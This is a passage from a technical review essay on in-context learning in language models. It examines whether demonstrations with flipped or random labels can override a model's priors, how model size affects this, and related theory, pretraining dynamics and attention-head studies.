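Results on other tasks were mixed. LLaMA-2 70B had no gap on hate speech. On AG News, where the flip shifted each of the four topic labels by one place so that "world" stories became "sports", its gap was 51 points, slightly more than the 7B model's 47. The older LLaMA 65B is almost as large as LLaMA-2 70B, yet it had gaps of 15 points on SST-2 and 46 on RTE, compared with 2 and 7 for the newer model. Differences in training probably explain part of this, and LLaMA-2 also has twice the context length.

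Models were less confident with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even where their accuracy was nearly the same. Kossen and colleagues measured confidence by entropy, which is zero when a model is certain and 0.69 when it splits its probability evenly between two labels. Flipping the SST-2 labels raised entropy by 0.52 at 7B, 0.48 at 13B and 0.17 at 70B. If a model had 99% confidence in a prediction under ordinary labels, those increases would lower its confidence to about 74% at 7B and 94% at 70B.

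The curves levelled off as demonstrations filled the prompts, and Kossen and colleagues concluded that pretraining has a permanent effect that demonstrations cannot remove. Telling the models about the flip, for example that "negative means positive", helped when there were few demonstrations but not when there were many. In the authorship task, by contrast, swapping the two names made little difference, as expected if the gap in the other tasks comes from the prior.

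Prompts of at most 140 demonstrations cannot establish that the prior's effect is "permanent". The dispute with Wei and colleagues is also partly about what counts as override. By Wei and colleagues' standard, a model that gives the flipped label 94% of the probability has overridden its prior, because it answers by the demonstrated mapping. Kossen and colleagues also require that the prior eventually stop affecting the predicted probabilities.

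*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* describes how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds as demonstrations accumulate. In the main tests, the demonstrations are yes-or-no questions answered as a narcissist or a nihilist would. The model at first gives such answers a low probability, which rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off within 128 demonstrations. Demonstrations can therefore overcome a preference in a fairly small, instruction-tuned model. But the tests are weak evidence about flipped labels, because "yes" and "no" keep their usual meanings. The paper also assumes that each demonstration adds less evidence than the last. If so, a curve that looks flat could still be rising slowly, so it is unclear whether hundreds of flipped demonstrations would close the gap that Kossen and colleagues found.

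### An override rate that can only be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, concludes that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot override the meanings of label words. The "semantic override rate" in the study is exactly zero for all eight models on all eight tasks. That rate is the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. Flipping always changes the label, so no answer can match both, and even a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would score zero.

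The accuracies in the same study are more informative. The table gives the percentage of SST-2 answers that matched the true labels.

| Model | 8 correct | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 84.2 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 90.7 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
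| Gemma-3-12B | 93.1 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

Given eight demonstrations with flipped labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label in 52.6% of its answers, and the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, in 62.6%. Accuracy was still falling steeply between four and eight demonstrations, and the experiment stopped at eight. Wei and colleagues normally used 32 demonstrations for a two-class task.

The prompts also discouraged models from following the flipped labels. Each began with an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review as POS or NEG, so a model that called a good review POS was following its instructions. Six of the eight models had also been instruction-tuned, which weakens the ability to follow flipped labels, as Wei and colleagues point out in their work on symbol tuning. Consistent with this, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B followed flipped labels less than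 the base version did.

Krishna Kumar's results don't clearly support a size threshold either. Among the Gemma models, the 12B followed the flipped labels most, but the 4B followed them less than the 1B. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024), however, found that flipped labels affected larger models more when given 16 demonstrations, whether or not the models were instruction-tuned.

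### Images that contradict what a model expects

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, have priors about what things look like. When shown a peacock with three legs and asked to count them, they often answer "2". In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) assembled 510 images that contradict such priors and 650 that agree with them. The tasks were counting legs, naming colours and shapes, and judging which way an object faces or where it stands.

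Sixteen demonstrations raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the contradictory images by 15.1 points at 32 billion parameters and 27.2 points at 235 billion. Accuracy on the ordinary images fell by 1.6 points at 32 billion and rose by 2.9 at 235 billion, so the demonstrations did more than teach the format of the answer. At 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the gains were smaller and less concentrated on the contradictory images. On the direction task, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the contradictory images fell by 11.5 points.

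This resembles the effect of size that Wei and colleagues reported, but the demonstrations don't introduce a new mapping, since "3" still means three. The model has to count the legs in the picture instead of recalling how many a peacock has. Wang, Wu and colleagues think that demonstrations mostly bring out abilities the model already has, such as this one. To check, they used pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no prior misleads the model and the counting itself is hard. Demonstrations did not reliably help, and they lowered accuracy for some numbers.

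Another of their controls supports the same conclusion. On leg counting, Qwen3-VL 32B scored 32.1% with no demonstrations and 54.4% with sixteen. Sixteen counting demonstrations from a different part of the benchmark raised the score to 43.5%, which is about half of that gain. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from learning that the task is to count what is visible, which is closer to task recognition than to task learning.

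The pairing of inputs with labels still affected the largest model's performance. On simple drawings, Qwen3-VL 235B scored 81.1% without demonstrations and 57.5% with 32 demonstrations whose labels were shuffled. The 2B model's score barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%. This is good evidence for the original claim that small models ignore the pairing, at least in this family, although the 2B model may instead have made little use of such a long prompt.

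Wang, Wu and colleagues did not test systematically flipped labels. Krishna Kumar did, but the text models tested this way had at most 12 billion parameters, so the results cannot show whether the largest text models of 2025 and 2026 still have the plateau that Kossen and colleagues reported.

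## Why size might change the balance: theory, pretraining and attention heads

Larger models respond more to the labels in a prompt, and one proposed reason is that they pick up weaker patterns in their input, along with more noise.

### Weak signals and noise

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* works this idea out for a transformer simple enough to solve exactly. The network has one layer and does linear regression on prompts like those of Garg and colleagues. Each input is a list of numbers, called features. To label a new input x, the network compares it with each demonstration and gives similar ones more influence:

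prediction = (1/M) Σⱼ yⱼ Σᵢ vᵢ xⱼᵢ xᵢ

Here M is the number of demonstrations, yⱼ is the label of demonstration j, xⱼᵢ is its i-th feature, and vᵢ is the weight that pretraining gives to that feature. The size of the model is its rank r, the number of features that can have a weight other than zero. The best solution keeps the r features that vary most and drops the rest. Each feature it keeps gets the weight

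vᵢ = N / ((N + 1)λᵢ + Σλ)

where λᵢ is the variance of feature i, Σλ is the sum of all the variances and N is the number of demonstrations in each training prompt.

For three features with variances 4, 1 and 0.25 and N = 20, the weights are about 0.22, 0.76 and 1.90. Features with lower variance get larger weights, but not large enough to fully make up for the lower variance. Multiplying each weight by its feature's variance gives the share of the true coefficient that the network recovers on average, which is 90%, 76% and 48%. A rank-1 network keeps only the first feature, because losing it would raise the mean squared error by 3.6, compared with 0.8 for the second and 0.1 for the third.

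The table compares rank 1 with rank 3 on prompts with 16 demonstrations, using the paper's formula for the error. Every coefficient that matters to the task is 1. "Noisy labels" have random errors with variance 4 added to them.

| What the labels depend on | Labels | Rank 1 error | Rank 3 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest feature only | clean | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Strongest feature only | noisy | 0.65 | 1.05 |
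| All three features | clean | 1.76 | 0.94 |
| All three features | noisy | 1.96 | 1.34 |

The larger network does better when the weak features matter and worse when they don't. Noisy labels worsen its performance by twice as much in either case (0.40 against 0.20). Wei and colleagues describe large models' response to changed labels as an ability, but in this theory the same response is a distraction. The right description depends on whether the person writing the prompt chose those labels deliberately.

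The team finds the same pattern in a second model, where the label depends on whether two hidden features match. Size here is the number of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier in the text. With eight features, two of them important, the smaller network needs four heads and the larger one needs eight, and the smaller one takes in half as much noise. They add that the networks differ in robustness only if there was noise in pretraining as well as in the prompt.

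Neither theoretical model explains why only large models follow flipped labels. Their labels have no prior meaning to override. Both also treat bad labels as random errors, whereas flipping every label is a consistent rule. In the regression formula, changing the sign of every yⱼ changes the sign of the prediction at any rank, so a small network follows a complete reversal as fully as a large one. In the second model, the best solution pairs each head with another that has opposite weights. Reversing every label swaps the outputs within each pair, so the prediction stays the same and no network of any size follows the reversal.

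The theory is more relevant to random or partly flipped labels. The team tested one of the theory's assumptions by adding an irrelevant sentence to each SST-2 review. In its final layer, Llama-2 13B attended mainly to the review, while the 70B model attended to both the review and the added sentence. This fits the idea that larger models take in more of the prompt, but the test compared only two models, and attending to a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence affected the answer.

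### From recognising a task to learning it

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, extend the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues to cover both recognition and learning. They assume that pretraining tasks form groups, each clustered around a typical task. Demonstrations change how probable an ideal predictor considers each group, which amounts to recognition, and move its estimate of the task within each group towards the rule in the prompt, which amounts to learning. If pretraining tasks vary little within their groups, recognition dominates when there are few demonstrations and learning takes over as they accumulate.

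A simplified case shows what this implies for flipped labels. Suppose there is one group, its typical coefficient is 1, and the demonstrations follow the reverse rule, with coefficient −1. If the average squared input is 1, the estimate after k demonstrations is

(1 − kδ) / (1 + kδ)

where δ is the variance of the coefficient within the group, divided by the variance of the label noise in pretraining. The estimate turns negative, and the model starts to follow the flip, once k exceeds 1/δ. That takes more than 9 demonstrations if δ is 1/9, and more than 81 if it is 1/81. So a model that has not overridden its prior after 16 demonstrations may still do so after 100.

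The estimate approaches −1 as demonstrations accumulate, so under the theory the prior has no permanent effect. But when δ is 1/9, the estimate is −0.88 after 140 demonstrations and −0.94 after 280, which could easily look like the plateau that Kossen and colleagues reported.

A model can also recognise the wrong task, in which case error rises before it falls as the number of demonstrations grows. Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 one demonstration of English-to-Korean translation, using a question about the colour of an apple. When they then gave it a question about bananas to translate, the model replied in Korean that bananas are yellow, because it had recognised the task as answering questions. They offer the same explanation for GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Accuracy fell from 76.2% with no demonstrations to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with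 more.

Their experiment with GPT-4 comes closest to flipped labels. Its demonstrations used the plus sign for a biased version of addition. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct under each rule.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary addition | Biased addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 63.8 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 66.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 50.7 | 39.5 |
| 8 | 20.7 | 75.6 |
| 16 | 14.9 | 83.2 |

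The first two demonstrations helped GPT-4 do ordinary addition, even though their sums were wrong by that rule. With eight demonstrations, it mostly followed the new rule they showed. A test with only two would have shown only task recognition. Lin and Lee found a similar change with random labels in Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, whose error rates began to rise as the number of demonstrations grew towards 128, far more than the 16 that Min and colleagues had usually used.

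The theory has no variable for model size because it assumes an ideal predictor with unlimited pretraining data. It could account for an effect of size if larger models behaved as though δ were larger, but Lin and Lee don't test this. They also acknowledge that their linear regression tasks differ greatly from the categorical, non-linear tasks in real pretraining data.

In any Bayesian account, a task that has zero probability after pretraining keeps zero probability however many demonstrations the prompt contains. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, show how a model could still carry out such a task by going through steps that it already knows. Their bound on the total error adds up the errors of the K steps:

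error ≤ Σₖ (βₖ e^(−αₖN) + εₖ)

For each step k, αₖ measures how quickly the N demonstrations distinguish that step from the alternatives, βₖ is a fixed difficulty, and εₖ is how far the model departs from the ideal predictor. More demonstrations reduce only the first part of each term, and one badly learned step can make the whole chain fail.

The theory doesn't directly cover flipped sentiment labels, although a model could handle them with such a chain by classifying the review and then swapping the label. The theory assumes that the plan is given and that the demonstrations show the result of every step, whereas a prompt with flipped labels shows only reviews and final answers. The choice of steps also matters. When Tong and colleagues had a three-billion-parameter Llama model add seven-digit numbers using a plan with operations it couldn't do reliably, it did worse than when it answered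 directly.

Their other experiments show how much accuracy depends on the demonstrations. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "capital" and "largest city", but "Australia → Sydney" rules out "capital". In a test that asked for the sport associated with a country, eight demonstrations that fit only one rule raised accuracy from 16% to 56% in a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and from 20% to 60% in one with 235 billion. The larger model was only 4 points more accurate in each case, a much smaller difference than the 40 points gained from better demonstrations.

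The consistency of the demonstrations also matters. When they showed sums but always wrote them with a multiplication sign, the larger Qwen3 model's probabilities for the correct answer gradually settled with more demonstrations. When the sign varied at random between multiplication, division and subtraction, the probabilities still fluctuated even with 50 demonstrations. This test used a single sum, so it only illustrates the theory, but it suggests why consistently flipped labels and random labels may have such different effects.

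### Competition during pretraining

If recognition and learning draw on the same limited capacity, a small model might have to give up some of one to gain the other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, looked for this trade-off in models saved at 16 points during pretraining. On 16 datasets, they measured recognition by accuracy with random labels and learning by accuracy with unrelated labels.

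A change between two successive saved versions of the model counts as competition when one score rises, the other falls and both change by more than one percentage point. The intensity is the size of the fall divided by the size of the rise. If recognition falls by 3 points while learning rises by 2, the intensity is 1.5. If learning rises by 6 instead, the intensity is 0.5. Intervals without competition have an intensity of zero.

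The best evidence on size comes from Pythia, a family of models trained with the same setup and ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Competition began earlier in the larger models but was weaker on average, though Pythia-1B did not fit the trend. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger network can give each ability more neurons of its own, but they did not look inside the models to check.

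This measure may not detect competition at all. Two scores that fluctuated independently, each as likely to rise as to fall, would move in opposite directions half the time. Wang and colleagues found competition in 38% of intervals for Pythia-6.9B and 56% for MiniCPM-2B, so these rates are little evidence of a trade-off. The rates also depend on how many saved versions of each model they compared. Going from 8 to 32 raised Pythia-6.9B's rate from 13% to 53% and lowered MiniCPM-2B's from 63% to 38%.

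Accuracy with random labels can also fall because a model has started to use the input-label pairs in the prompt. This would look like competition between task recognition and task learning, even though only task learning had changed.

Across models, more intense competition correlated with lower final accuracy on gold labels (−0.71). In an earlier preprint with the same title, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) reported a correlation of −0.59 for a slightly different set of models. Larger models tend to have both less competition and higher accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that competition harms in-context learning. The preprint also reported that accuracy tended to rise during periods of competition in training (78% of the time for MiniCPM-2B), whereas the published paper reports that it tended to stall or fall.

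Wang and colleagues also combined the predictions of two saved versions of Pythia-1B, the one that did best with random labels and the one that did best with unrelated labels. Together they scored 56.3%, compared with 44.6% for Pythia-1B on its own and 52.8% for Pythia-12B. So a small model may do worse partly because it has trouble using both abilities at once. But combining predictions often improves accuracy anyway, and the researchers did not combine versions of Pythia-12B.

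### Attention heads for recognition and learning

Task recognition and task learning could compete for capacity only if they shared parts of the network. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* reports that the two depend largely on different attention heads. Each head adds its output to a running vector, and the model predicts the next word by comparing the final vector with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary.

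The researchers give every head two scores. The recognition score is the size of the part of the head's output that lies in the space spanned by the label words' vectors. The learning score is how much the output favours the correct label over the others, divided by the recognition score. Suppose the vectors for "positive" and "negative" have length 1 and are at right angles, and "positive" is correct. A head that adds 3 to both labels has a recognition score of 4.2 and a learning score of 0. A head that adds 1 to "positive" and subtracts 1 from "negative" scores 1.4 on both.

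They then removed the top 3% of heads of each kind, about 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, and averaged the results over seven datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were one of the task's labels, correct or not, fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10 points but accuracy fell by about 30, so the model still usually answered with a label but often chose the wrong one.

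In a steering experiment, the team recorded the heads' outputs on prompts with demonstrations and added them to the model's vector on prompts without any. In classification, adding the recognition heads' outputs raised accuracy to about the same level as giving demonstrations, and adding the learning heads' outputs helped less. The learning heads helped more when the task was to write a favourable or unfavourable film review, which makes sense because a free-form review has no fixed set of labels to recognise.

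The results also clarify the role of induction heads, which many researchers consider central to in-context learning. An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current word or symbol and copies what came after them. At the last colon of a sentiment prompt, it attends to the labels that followed the earlier colons. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% for recognition but only around the middle for learning. Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing recognition heads. Induction heads seem mainly to make the label words available as answers, which may help explain why Liu's models repeated a label that every demonstration shared.

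However, the study defines recognition more narrowly than Pan and colleagues. It counts choosing the right label as learning, even if the choice comes from the model's prior. If a model ignored the demonstrations and labelled a favourable review "positive", the heads that favour "positive" would still get high learning scores. The learning heads attended mostly to the test input, not to the labels in the demonstrations. They may be detecting the review's sentiment as they would without any demonstrations, so their presence is not evidence that the model learned a mapping.

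When the team replaced the labels with digits, removing the recognition heads it had found with ordinary labels did little harm. This also complicates the account of recognition heads, because they seem tied to words with particular meanings rather than able to handle any labels a prompt uses.

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, separate solving the task from naming the answer. They ran a model on one prompt with the labels "true" and "false", and on another with these replaced by "cat" and "dog" respectively. They then copied the vector at the last position from a given layer of the first run into the same layer of the second. If the copied vector carries the solution and the later layers only convert it into a label, then when the first run would have answered "true" and the second "dog", the second should answer "cat", which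 neither run would have given without the copied vector.

In Gemma-7B, this happened at least 70% of the time in nearly all settings when the researchers copied the vector from layers 18 to 20. Copying from earlier layers usually left the answer as "dog", and copying from later ones increasingly produced "true". To test whether the vector carried only the test sentences, leaving the later layers to solve the task, they gave the first run a different task, which the second run otherwise had no information about. The copied vector still often changed the answer to fit that task, though less consistently.

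This is good evidence that models can handle renamed labels by solving a familiar task and then translating the answer, like the chain of known steps that Tong and colleagues describe. But Tao and colleagues mostly examined cases in which the model was at least 70% accurate, and they replaced the label words without reversing them. Their results therefore don't show whether small models fail on flipped labels because the translation step is weak or because the words' usual meanings override it.

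Neither study of models' internal parts tests the effect of size. The attention-head study covers six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, and Tao and colleagues' study covers four with 7 to 70 billion, but both use the range to check that their findings hold across models. Tao and colleagues found the two-step process in models with 7 billion parameters, so it does not require a very large model. To explain the effect of size, researchers would have to measure how the heads or the translation step change across a family such as Pythia, whose members differ only in size.
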